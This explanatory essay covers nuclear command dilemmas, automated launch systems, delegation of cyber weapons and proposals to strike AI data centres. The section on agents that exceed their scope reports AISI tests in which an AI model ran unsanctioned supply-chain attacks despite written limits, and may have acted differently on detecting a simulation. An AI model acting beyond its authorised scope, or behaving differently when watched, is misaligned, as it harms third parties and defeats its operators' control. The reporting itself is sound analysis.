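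The earlier model of key-holders shows the size of the trade-off. Suppose that any of seven commanders can launch alone, and that each has a 1 per cent chance of acting wrongly when something tempts or misleads him. The chance that at least one acts wrongly is 1 − 0.99⁷, or about 6.8 per cent, while the chance that all seven fail to carry out a valid instruction is negligible. If any two of the seven had to agree, the chance of wrongful use would fall to about 0.2 per cent. But the commanders would then have to reach one another after an attack had cut them off from the president, possibly through the same communications that had just failed.

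The conditions are also hard to write. Instructions that list exact circumstances may not cover the attack that happens, and loose ones leave a general to decide whether to start a nuclear war. Feaver and Geers add that taking back control would be simple in theory but difficult in a fast-moving crisis. They also warn that politicians and officers can gradually come to understand the same policy differently, as McNamara and Strategic Air Command apparently did over the Minuteman locks.

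Whether these risks are worth taking depends on how vulnerable the leadership and its forces are. If submarines can wait for hours or days, surviving leaders have time to restore contact, and pre-delegation helps little. It helps much more if a state has only a few missiles and an enemy could destroy them in the first hour.

### The British letter of last resort

A new British prime minister writes identical letters by hand to the commanders of the country's four missile submarines, telling them what to do if an attack destroys the government. Each submarine carries its letter in a safe, and the commander opens it only if he concludes that this has happened. The prime minister's options reportedly include ordering the commander to retaliate, hold fire, decide for himself or place the submarine under an ally's command. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened.

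Eisenhower's instructions gave commanders permission to act, even while the president was alive if there was no time to consult him. A letter of last resort can contain a decision, including one not to retaliate, and takes effect only after the government is gone. It therefore leaves less to the commander's judgement, although he still has to decide whether the government has been destroyed.

However, Narang points out that British submarines carry all the information needed to launch their missiles, so a crew can fire without opening the safe that holds the letter. Britain depends on the discipline of its crews to prevent unauthorised use. Both countries accepted this risk at sea because a submarine that needs a code from home may be useless after the attack it is supposed to deter.

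An enemy knows that the letters exist but not what the prime minister wrote. A prime minister who privately decides against retaliation can therefore still benefit from the enemy's fear of it.

### Making the threat believable

Readiness deters an attack only if the adversary believes the weapons would be used, that is, only if the threat is credible. Suppose an attacker would gain *G* if nobody retaliated and lose *L* if someone did, and it puts the chance of retaliation at *p*. On a simple calculation, it attacks only if (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pL*, which means *p* must be below *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the loss would be 99 times the gain, the attacker is deterred if it believes the chance of retaliation is above 1 per cent.

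This helps explain how an uncertain arrangement such as the letter can work, and why secrecy weakens deterrence. If an attacker is convinced that killing the president will prevent retaliation, its estimate of *p* falls towards zero, even if seven generals have sealed instructions to fire. Secret pre-delegation would ensure retaliation, but it would have failed to prevent the attack.

Publishing the rules creates the opposite problem. Feaver and Geers observe that revealing some information helps deterrence, but too much helps an enemy find ways to defeat the system. If an enemy knew which commanders could order a launch, it could try to kill them too. If it knew they could act only after losing contact for an hour, it could leave one telephone line working to keep them from gaining that authority. Narang warns that an adversary with a full map of a command system might be able to disable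 the entire nuclear force.

A state can reduce this conflict by announcing that retaliation does not depend on one person while hiding who else can order it, where they are and what would trigger their authority. The British letters do something similar. General Power's remark to Congress about his conditional authority signaled to the Soviet Union that killing the president might not prevent retaliation, without revealing how the arrangement worked. But an announcement without details is easy to fake, so an adversary may discount it.

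Threats to use nuclear weapons first against another nuclear power are harder to believe than threats to retaliate, because carrying them out would invite destruction. The economist Thomas Schelling suggested that a state could still make such a threat believable by raising the risk that events would get out of control. In his example, two climbers are tied together on a mountain. One cannot believably threaten to jump, since both would die, but he can move closer to the edge, where either might slip. A state can similarly raise the risk of losing control by giving nuclear weapons to battlefield commanders.

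Scholars disagree about whether this works. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026) contrasts Schelling's theory with the work of Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who used statistics and case studies and found little evidence that nuclear threats achieve much beyond self-defence. A threat also needs assurance, the adversary's belief that it will be spared if it complies.

### Early delegation and the danger in a crisis

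Arceneaux argues that early delegation makes a crisis more likely to end in nuclear use, even if neither side crosses the other's declared red line. He expects three problems when a state loosens control just as a crisis begins. Its opponent may see missiles leaving their bases and conclude that the state is preparing to attack. Officers suddenly gain influence over nuclear decisions, and their operations may diverge from their government's policy. The change also comes when each side is unsure what the other is doing, so misunderstandings are more likely.

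Peacetime delegation is also dangerous, because a commander about to be overrun may fire without asking. Arceneaux considers assertive control the safest in a crisis, but states that choose it may be unable to retaliate after a first strike. Narang gives the example of Pakistan, which might have ten red lines in a war instead of one because each brigadier with a battery of short-range missiles would have his own.

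Narang notes that the danger of losing control may also strengthen the deterrent, because a potential invader knows that crossing the border could put nuclear weapons in the hands of frightened officers. Early delegation prevents a war if this danger deters the invader, but it makes nuclear use more likely if the invader attacks anyway because it misjudges the danger or thinks the defender is bluffing.

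No commander has ever used delegated authority to fire a nuclear weapon, so no historical case can settle the matter. Arceneaux has the stronger argument once fighting has begun, because by then the threat has failed to deter the invasion but the risk of unauthorised use remains. He advises governments facing such states to end crises quickly, before the opponent hands its weapons to its commanders or those commanders come under attack.

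### Automated launch

The most extreme form of pre-delegation gives launch authority to a machine. The Soviet Union came close with a system called Dead Hand or Perimeter. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, once someone had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked for a working communications link to the leadership. If there was none, it passed launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.

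A commander who loses contact with the president may not know whether the president is dead or communications have failed. Dead Hand addressed this problem by also requiring evidence of a nuclear explosion, but it still left the last decision to a person. A fully automated system would remove that person, and so the chance that he would refuse, hesitate or die before acting, which would help meet the "always" demand after a surprise attack. In *War on the Rocks*, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs such a system because new weapons leave too little time to respond to a first strike.

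The machine would also remove the last chance for someone to doubt the warning. In September 1983, a Soviet early warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm because, according to War on the Rocks, he thought the number of missiles was suspiciously low and radars had not picked them up. An automated system could apply the same tests only if its designers had thought of them beforehand. If it followed its instructions and launched on a false reading, that would be an authorised mistake, because a leader had ordered it to respond to such readings. A launch contrary to its instructions would be an accident.

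Systems based on machine learning, which find patterns in data instead of following fixed rules, raise further difficulties. Schwartz and Horowitz note that people cannot easily see how these systems reach their decisions, and that very little data from real nuclear wars exists to train them. An attacker might also hack an automated system to set it off or to stop it from responding.

Automation may make nuclear threats more believable. A leader who threatens to start a nuclear war may lose his nerve, and his opponents know it. A computer will not hold back because a launch would be suicidal, unless someone has programmed it to. By switching on an automatic system, a leader could give up his ability to back down, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window.

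### The experiment with British MPs and citizens

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea by asking British people to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia, which Britain and the other NATO members are committed to defending, in 2030. President Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if the alliance used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version Putin kept the decision to himself, and in the other an artificial intelligence system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order.

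In the first survey, in September 2023, 800 citizens each read one of the two versions. On average, those who read about the automated threat put the chance of Russian nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read about the ordinary one, and the chance of accidental use over 13 points higher. Twenty per cent of them strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 10.9 per cent of the other group. The automated version did not significantly increase their sense of threat from Russia or their support for military spending.

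A second survey in February 2024, of about 1,060 citizens, left out the sentences stating whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. People still found the automated threat more credible. They were also somewhat less willing to defy it, but this difference could have been due to chance.

In October 2024 the researchers surveyed 117 members of Parliament. Because the sample was small, each MP answered questions about both versions, in random order. They had first read about a vaguer warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. The 2025 draft by Schwartz and Horowitz gives their average answers to all three:

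| | Vague warning | Nuclear threat, Putin decides | Nuclear threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO defies the threat | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to defying the threat, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Expected chance of accidental nuclear use | not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Automating the threat barely changed the MPs' estimate of whether Russia would use nuclear weapons, and the small difference in expected accidents could easily be chance. But support for defying Putin was about nine percentage points lower under the automated threat, which corresponds to ten or eleven of the 117 MPs. On the seven-point scale, replacing the vague warning with an explicit nuclear threat lowered support by 0.39, and automating the threat lowered it by only another 0.18.

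Oddly, the MPs became more cautious without thinking nuclear use more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar machine, and preferred to avoid the worst outcome. The MPs may also have thought that voters would more readily forgive them for giving in to a computer that nobody could bargain with. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

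*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), an article for a wider audience, reports that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. Only the second finding holds for the MPs. The gain in credibility comes from the public surveys, and the people who would advise or decide in a real crisis resemble the MPs more than the public.

The survey also doesn't test the hardest part of making such a threat, which is convincing the opponent that it is real. Respondents learned that intelligence agencies had confirmed the order and, in the automated version, that the system was on. A real government would have to find this out for itself and might suspect a bluff. The researchers acknowledge that doubt could weaken the threat, but they think even the possibility that the system was active could frighten an opponent. MPs answering a questionnaire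 also face no pressure from allies, receive no secret briefings and bear no responsibility for the outcome. Few of them are nuclear experts, and the results come from one country and one imagined crisis.

The experiment concerns an aggressor trying to keep others from interfering with its invasion, whereas Dead Hand's purpose was to guarantee retaliation after a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. The results therefore provide no direct evidence that automation would deter such an attack. They do suggest that a reckless leader might see some advantage in automating a threat, though probably only a modest one over an ordinary nuclear threat.

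### Keeping a human in control

The United States, China, Britain and France have made some public commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz note that Russia, the country in their scenario, has not. President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, reached an understanding on this, and a speaker on a Lawfare podcast said that, as far as the speaker knew, President Trump had not rescinded it.

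By 2026 the debate had moved on to what such commitments require in practice. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls the principle of a "human in the loop" necessary but insufficient, because states have no agreed definitions, rules or ways to hold one another to account. The association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that human authority over launches will be meaningful only if security agreements turn the principle into operational safeguards.

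A state could formally keep the promise while a machine in effect makes the decision. Suppose an AI system analyses the satellite data, reports an attack and recommends a response, and the president has six minutes to decide whether to approve it. The president makes the final choice, but may have no grounds for disagreeing. People also tend to trust computers' recommendations too much, which is known as automation bias, so the next officer in Petrov's position might accept the warning without questioning it.

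A useful safeguard would give the people judging a warning a source of information that did not pass through the AI system, like the separate feeds of June 1980, and enough time to consult it. If the president and the AI system rely on the same faulty data, the president's judgment adds little protection.

These safeguards would slow a launch somewhat, which matters most to states that fear losing their weapons or leaders within minutes. They would also be hard to verify. To confirm that a launch system needed a human decision, an outside inspector would have to learn a good deal about how it worked, and a rival could use the same knowledge to disable it.

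## Which weapons have the dilemma, and the test of cyber weapons

Every army wants its rifles and shells to work whenever ordered and never otherwise, but presidents don't carry codes for them as some do for nuclear weapons. Comparing ordinary weapons with nuclear ones suggests a test for which other weapons have the dilemma, including newer ones such as cyber weapons.

### Four conditions

Four conditions together produce the dilemma. They are a reconstruction from the nuclear case, not an established test.

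- Failure to fire when ordered is intolerable.
- Wrongful use, meaning use by accident or without authority, is intolerable.
- Measures that serve one demand harm the other.
- Neither time nor spare force offers a way out. Leaders can't wait until they are sure, and they have nothing else to use if the weapon fails.

Both kinds of failure are tolerable with an artillery shell. If the shell is a dud, the gunners fire another. If a crew fires without orders, people may die, but the damage stays local. Armies therefore make do with training, safety catches and rules of engagement.

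If only one kind of failure is intolerable, designers can guard against that one. An aircraft's decoy flares must work when a heat-seeking missile approaches, but wasting one does little harm, so a sensor can release them at the slightest sign of danger. Conversely, nobody needs a warhead awaiting dismantlement to work, so its owner can remove the parts that would let it explode.

A weapon that its controllers can recall after launch largely avoids the conflict between the two demands. A commander with a doubtful warning can send bombers into the air and call them back if the warning proves false. In the key-holder model, a single holder acts wrongly 1 per cent of the time. If a recall signal stops 99 per cent of those launches, wrongful use falls to 0.01 per cent. The added risk of failing to fire depends on how often someone sends a recall by mistake or an enemy forges one. If false recalls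 stop 1 per cent of genuine strikes, failure to fire rises from 1 to 1.99 per cent, the same as if a second holder had to agree. If they stop only one genuine strike in 10,000, it rises to 1.01 per cent.

Time can help even when nobody can recall the weapon. Suppose a president has a month to decide on a strike and send the order, and the weapons will survive that long. A radio link with a 50% chance of working each day will almost certainly carry the order, because the chance of thirty independent failures in a row is about one in a billion. Meanwhile, officials can check the intelligence and a second person can approve the strike, so tight locks add little risk that an authorized strike will fail. War on the Rocks' *When Should the President Use Nuclear Weapons?* describes the American nuclear system as built for the opposite case, the most time-constrained circumstances imaginable. It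 adds that without such urgency, the legitimacy of using nuclear weapons would be in serious question.

Spare forces also give leaders more choice in how tightly to control each weapon. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) describes land-based missiles as the quickest American nuclear forces to react, submarine missiles as the most survivable and bombers as the most flexible. It says that an enemy cannot destroy all three at once. A president who trusts the submarines to survive an attack can accept tighter controls on the other forces. But spare weapons also need guarding, so buying more of them helps "always" more than "never".

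The conditions can hold to different degrees, and they can change within days for the same weapon. A state may have plenty of time in peacetime and almost none a week later.

### Feaver and Geers on cyber weapons

A cyber weapon combines malicious software with a way into the target's computers. It can disrupt or destroy those computers or the machinery they run. In their 2017 chapter, Feaver and Geers asked whether American commanders should receive advance authority to use such weapons, as some nuclear commanders once did.

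They saw three similarities with the nuclear case: speed, surprise and specialisation. Malicious code travels much faster than a missile, so it may do damage before commanders have gathered any evidence. The most advanced attacks exploit flaws that only the attacker knows, which makes them almost impossible to prepare for. Computer security is also so technical that few political leaders can master it.

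All three favour delegation. Feaver and Geers thought that authority over cyber weapons would have to go further down the chain of command than nuclear authority had. Even an officer with full authority might be too slow against the fastest attacks, so networks would need automated defences.

But two differences made them cautious. Cyber attacks have weaker effects, which are often temporary and sometimes quickly reversible. The United States also endures low-level cyber attacks every day, whereas it never fought the nuclear war it spent the Cold War preparing for.

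Cyber attacks are also harder to attribute. "Ballistic missiles have a return address", as Feaver and Geers put it, but the trail of a cyber attack often ends at a hacked and abandoned computer. In 2008 the Pentagon found malicious code on the networks of US Central Command, including classified ones. It suspected a foreign intelligence agency, perhaps a Russian one, but could not be sure. The code had arrived on a flash drive, so the Pentagon banned its personnel worldwide from using flash drives, a defence that worked whoever the attacker was.

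This is why Feaver and Geers expected any pre-delegation to be mainly defensive. In their scheme, officers could block an attack without knowing who had sent it, but significant retaliation would require firm attribution. If blocking was not enough, officers might end the malicious process on the attacking computer, and only then shut the computer down. Even this carries a risk, because the computer might also serve a hospital.

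They concluded that cyber attacks do not threaten the United States with an apocalypse, "at least not yet", and therefore do not pose the always/never dilemma. Earlier in the chapter, they claimed only that the dilemma would not apply to cyber weapons "quite like" it applies to nuclear ones.

Only the weaker effects of cyber weapons bear on whether the dilemma exists. Officers who struck the wrong country on proper orders would be making an authorised mistake, which breaks neither the "always" nor the "never" demand. Uncertainty about who launched an attack is a good reason not to let officers retaliate on their own, but it would be just as good a reason if cyber weapons were as destructive as nuclear ones.

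The argument from weak effects also has a gap, because it mostly concerns attacks on the United States, while the dilemma concerns weapons that the United States would use itself. If an enemy can do little harm, the failure of an American weapon matters less, but that doesn't limit the harm the weapon could do if used wrongly. A country could therefore suffer only minor attacks and still own a cyber weapon whose mistaken release would do unacceptable harm. Feaver and Geers mention a possible example, a reported American plan called Nitro Zeus, which would have disabled Iran's air defences, its communications and crucial parts of its power grid.

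### Who may order an American cyber attack

In October 2012 President Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 20, a secret order that leaked the following year. It required the president's approval for cyber operations likely to have significant consequences, such as loss of life or serious damage to property. It allowed emergency defensive action without that approval when there was no time to obtain it, much as Eisenhower's nuclear instructions had done.

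A 2013 report by Maren Leed, quoted by Feaver and Geers, found that neither the procedures nor the tools were robust enough to delegate offensive authority beyond the very limited existing uses. But a 2015 Naval War College paper argued that US Cyber Command, the military's organisation for cyber operations, should decentralise its decisions because events in cyberspace move so quickly.

President Trump moved towards delegation in August 2018 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13). *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime*, an analysis from the law firm Wiley, says that NSPM-13 focused on delegating the defense secretary's legal powers so that Cyber Command could conduct offensive operations more nimbly. According to PubKGroup's *Biden Administration Reconsidering “Unprecedented” Authorities for Military Cyber Operations*, the military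 could now start operations without first asking the White House.

This went beyond the defensive role that Feaver and Geers had recommended a year earlier. They had noted, however, that nuclear pre-delegation spread beyond defensive weapons, and thought cyber pre-delegation was even more likely to do so because cyber weapons do less damage. NSPM-13 also differs in purpose from Eisenhower's instructions, which were for emergencies. It lets the military act without White House approval even when the president is easy to reach.

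The Biden administration began reviewing NSPM-13. Before releasing its new cyber strategy on 6 March 2026 (BISI, *Trump's Cyber Strategy*), the second Trump administration also planned to re-examine the memorandum, according to Briefly's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy*. In September, DiMolfetta's *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (2026) reported that officials had previewed a separate Pentagon strategy emphasising offensive operations and AI. Because NSPM-13 is classified, outsiders cannot tell exactly how damaging an operation the military may start without White House approval.

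A memorandum that Trump signed on 12 August 2026 sets clearer limits. It lets vetted private companies attack foreign criminal networks. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) puts the programme under two directors, one from the Department of Justice and one from the Department of Homeland Security. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *US memo lets private firms run offensive cyber operations* that state-directed hackers are not legitimate targets.

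The companies have the ability to attack, but the directors must authorize each operation in writing, according to Help Net Security's *White House authorizes private US companies to hack foreign criminal networks* (2026). The directors may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or that would amount to a use of force under international law. A company that finds it has hit an American system by mistake must stop at once and report it.

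These rules fit the four conditions. The government delegates operations whose failure or misuse it can tolerate, but does not delegate to the directors any that might kill people. It also relies on companies to stop after a mistake, which would make no sense for a missile. But the safeguards are mostly legal and financial, including a bond of at least $1 million that a company can forfeit. The published rules describe no equivalent of a coded lock that would physically prevent a company from acting without approval.

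### How access to a target runs out

A cyber weapon may stop working overnight, unlike a missile in a silo, which will probably still work next year. To prepare a cyber weapon, attackers have to find a flaw in the target's defences, enter the network, learn how it works and stay hidden until they receive an order. At any point the defenders may repair the flaw, replace the machine or notice the intruder. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA whom Feaver and Geers cite, observed that a president can order the bombing of a factory at any time, while a sophisticated cyber attack takes months or years to prepare.

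Suppose, as an illustration, that an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of losing access each month. The chance that the access still works is 54 per cent after one year and 29 per cent after two. With three independent ways in, the chance that at least one survives the first year is about 90 per cent. But if all three depend on the same flaw, a single repair would close them all.

This decay makes "always" harder to guarantee, and the obvious remedies tend to weaken "never". Planting software in more networks creates more places where it could go off by accident and more chances for the target to find it. Feaver and Geers point out that a victim has to treat an intrusion at a sensitive military site as a possible prelude to an attack. Letting officers strike before an opening closes makes a missed opening less likely, but it also gives them more opportunity to act without the leadership's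 approval.

Access can also decay while a government is finding out who attacked it. In the same illustration, the chance of losing access during a two-month investigation is about one in ten. The government also cannot easily prove to a rival that it has access, because the rival would then know where to look. The same difficulty would affect cyber sabotage of a rival's AI project.

Attackers may now lose access to target systems sooner. After tests of new AI models in late 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. The more closely defenders follow this advice, the less time an attacker can rely on any one flaw.

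The same tests suggest that attackers may also regain access faster. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had OpenAI models try to take control of part of a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which had strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, in a median of 15.4 hours and at a cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded every time, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

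If a state could break into a real target within a day, losing access would matter much less. It could keep fewer hidden footholds in peacetime and wait for an order before breaking in. But Zero Energy was much easier than a military target in wartime. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human or AI defenders responded to the intrusion, and some of Windows' usual protections were off. A mistake in the network's setup also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. And an attacker who wants to stop a power station must understand its machinery as well as gain control of its computers.

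### Software agents that exceed their scope

Faster attacks would depend on software agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with many steps without waiting for instructions at each one. These agents could break the "never" demand in a new way, because an agent properly ordered to attack one target may then attack another.

On 28 September 2026 AISI announced that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the rates at which each model completed such an attack outside the scope of the test:

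| Model | Runs with a completed supply-chain attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | None |

AISI ran the tests before GPT-6 Astra's public release, with the filters that normally block cyber attacks switched off. After AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to listed, local parts of the environment, the model still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. When the model asked for permission, an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. According to AISI, the main limitation is that the model may have detected signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

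The rates therefore do not predict how often a military agent would exceed its orders on a real network, but they show that clear written limits were not enough to keep this model within its scope. A coded lock works regardless of what the soldier believes his orders are. The closest equivalent for an agent would be a technical barrier that confines it to the systems it may attack. This is practical in a test, where the designers know the whole network. In a real attack, the agent may have to cross unfamiliar computers to reach its target, so a tight barrier could also stop an authorised operation.

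Simulation at least allows far more testing than nuclear weapons had. Confirming the American nuclear safety standard from experience would take about three million years, whereas a computer could in principle complete three million simulated runs without harming anyone. But these runs would prove little if the agent behaved differently outside the simulation.

### Whether "not yet" still holds

Feaver and Geers' conclusion would become outdated if cyber weapons did much more damage, or if states came to depend on them for something no other weapon could do. The evidence from 2026 shows that attacks have become faster and cheaper, but not that they have become more destructive. Even on speed, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre warned that the Zero Energy result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

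The conclusion still holds for most cyber weapons. If an attack on a criminal group's servers fails, the operators can try again, and if they hit the wrong server, someone can usually restore it. Even Nitro Zeus, whose wrongful use could have endangered many civilians, would not clearly have met all four conditions, because the United States had spare force and could have bombed the same air defences and power stations.

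A stronger candidate is software hidden in a rival's nuclear command network, which its owner would count on to stop a launch during a war. If it failed, millions of people could die, and perhaps no other weapon could act in time. But if it went off by mistake, or the rival found it during a crisis, the rival might conclude that a nuclear strike was coming. The owner could also lose access to the network at any moment, so it would have reason to authorize officers in advance to use the software. The always/never dilemma would then apply to this cyber weapon almost as fully as it does to a nuclear one.

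## Proposals to strike AI infrastructure, and strikes that have happened

Some strategists want governments to be ready to use cyber weapons, and if necessary missiles, to stop a rival from building a dangerously powerful AI system. The targets would be AI infrastructure, meaning the data centres, chips, power supply and networks used to train and run large AI systems. In 2026 Iran, Russia and Ukraine all attacked data centres, but as part of wars they were already fighting.

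### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, described a deterrence regime they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without expecting to be destroyed itself. Under MAIM, a state that aggressively tries to dominate AI on its own can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

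Their argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost every intellectual task. A state that built such a system and kept control of it might be able to disarm or dominate the others. If the state lost control, everyone might be in danger. Rivals would have reason to stop the project in either case, so they would not need to work out which was more likely.

Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, but under MAIM, a state that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival's AI project succeeds, because afterwards it may be too late. It must therefore judge from intelligence how close the project is to succeeding and what the rival intends to do with it.

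Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worried most about a project in which AI systems take over AI research and produce better successors faster than people can follow. They did not want ordinary commercial AI, such as a hospital's system for reading scans, to trigger sabotage. But the same chips can often serve either purpose, so a satellite photograph of a data centre would not show which one they were being used for.

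They described a ladder of escalation that begins with secret measures and ends in open conflict:

1. Spies find out what the rival is building and where.
2. Insiders or hackers covertly damage the project, for example by tampering with the files of a model in training.
3. Hackers openly attack the power stations or cooling systems that the data centre needs.
4. Missiles or aircraft strike the data centre itself.
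5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Each step is harder to hide than the one before. "Superintelligence Strategy" argues that physical strikes would probably be unnecessary because the earlier steps would be enough. However, hackers can lose access to a network before they need it. The paper also argues that sabotage is easy enough that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, though critics dispute this.

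Several measures were meant to keep this arrangement stable. States would make known that they were ready to sabotage rival AI projects and explain the ladder of escalation in advance, so that a rival would not doubt the threat or mistake a limited attack for the start of a general war. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would allow inspections to confirm that projects stayed within agreed limits, perhaps by AI systems so that foreign officials would not see secret code.

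The threat is credible when rivals are known to be ready to carry it out. Inspections provide assurance by letting a state prove that it is staying within the limits. Without that proof, it has little reason to expect restraint from its rivals.

The idea of bombing a data centre to stop dangerous AI is older than MAIM. The AI critic Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested in 2023 that countries should be ready to "destroy a rogue data center by airstrike", according to Futurism. He wanted strikes to enforce a worldwide ban on training the most powerful systems. MAIM does not depend on such a ban, because each state would act to protect itself.

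### What Stokes recommends

On 27 August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a report by Jacob Stokes, deputy director of its Indo-Pacific security programme and a former White House official. The following month, news outlets ran headlines saying he wanted to bomb China. A typical one, from TechRadar, was *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across many kinds of tasks.

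In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Stokes advises American policymakers to run an exercise exploring when and how the United States might intervene to keep China from building AGI. He also wants them to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first, and to develop a technically sophisticated way of tracking the inputs to AGI and the performance of the leading systems. He further recommends creating diplomatic channels to discuss AGI with China and with American allies. The executive summary does not mention bombing.

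He still wants the government to study strikes, among other options. TechRadar quotes him as suggesting that a state that is behind could "try to sabotage the leading state's AGI systems", using infiltrators or cyberattacks. He thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. His final option is to use missiles and bombs, which he calls "the most dangerous" option and the most likely to escalate. Futurism quotes him as warning that bombing would "cross a major threshold" in relations between the two countries.

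At an online event in September, Stokes said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should begin to assess what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. They would also have to work out which sites to attack, with which weapons, and how likely an attack was to start a general war. Stokes was recommending that the agencies study strikes, though headlines reported that he wanted to carry them out. The study would include preventive strikes, made before China had AGI.

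Other parts of his analysis weaken the case for striking. He assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists only to explore the consequences, and declines to predict whether it will arrive, although TechRadar claims that he treats it as inevitable. He also argues that building AGI first would not automatically make a country dominant, because the country would still have to turn it into wealth, military power or influence without sacrificing too much, and might fail. If he is right, a government might gain little by going to war to stop a rival from building AGI first. He adds that AGI may not arrive suddenly or visibly, in which case nobody could say exactly when it was time to intervene.

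Stokes's plan is also less even-handed than MAIM. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang described a threat of sabotage that would restrain any state's bid for dominance, including an American one. Stokes asks how the United States might stop China, or copy its technology, while continuing its own work. TechRadar asks whether China would then be justified in bombing American data centres to protect itself.

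William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, said that it would be "the height of recklessness" to strike Chinese data centres because of how China might use them in future. *Military strikes on China's data centers*, an editorial in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, was harsher. It called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and warned that the think tank's ideas might become American policy, given its close ties to officials. The newspaper's reaction suggests that even a published proposal for an exercise can look like a threat to the country it concerns.

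### Iran's strikes on Amazon

In March 2026, early in the war that began with American and Israeli strikes on Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. AWS rents computing power and storage to other organisations. Forever Wars' *When The War Goes AI, The Data Centers Will Be Targets* quotes the Financial Times as saying this is believed to be the first military attack on the American companies that dominate cloud computing. Iran also claimed to have attacked Microsoft data centres, but Microsoft had reported no outages at the time.

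Iran's later threats show its purpose more clearly than the strikes do. Forever Wars, a national security newsletter, interprets the strikes as an attempt to hit the cloud storage of Iran's enemies, and as a sign that Iran took the American military's use of AI seriously. The newsletter inferred this from the targets rather than from an Iranian government explanation. On 31 March Iran's Revolutionary Guards named 18 American technology firms, including Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir, as legitimate targets, according to a news report quoted in *Data Centers As Sitting Ducks* (Arnold, 2026).

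The drones broke equipment, and *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (Connor Martin, Council on Foreign Relations) reports that they also disrupted the power supply and set off fire suppression systems, which caused water damage. Amazon expected a prolonged recovery. In September, about six months later, it said that it was "unable to restore access to the resources and data" held only at two of the sites. By then most customers were working again from other regions, using backups or data they had copied. Mint (2026) points out that restoring a service is different from recovering its data. Customers that kept the only copy of their records at one of those two sites may have lost them permanently.

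TechRadar claims that the strikes knocked American military systems offline, but gives no details. Amazon described only its customers' losses. Any American retaliation specifically for the attacks on the data centres is also hard to identify, because the United States was already bombing Iran when the drones hit them.

In mid-October, after the fighting had paused, Iran's security chief warned that data centres and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if the war resumed. Martin notes that AWS has promised to replace damaged equipment, but that neither it nor the other American cloud companies in the region can promise customers that such disruptions won't happen again. The cost of insuring these sites has also risen.

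### Russian and Ukrainian strikes

Russia and Ukraine had extended their drone attacks that year from refineries and power stations to ports, ships and warehouses. In September Russia began a campaign against Ukrainian data centres and telecommunications, including sites in central Kyiv. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers* reports that from 23 September Russian attacks damaged or destroyed data centres belonging to at least eight Ukrainian companies. One attack temporarily cut off the internet for 100,000 households, according to Daily Sabah's *Drone hits data center of Russia's 'Google' in 1st for Ukraine war*. Ukraine began moving some of its digital infrastructure underground.

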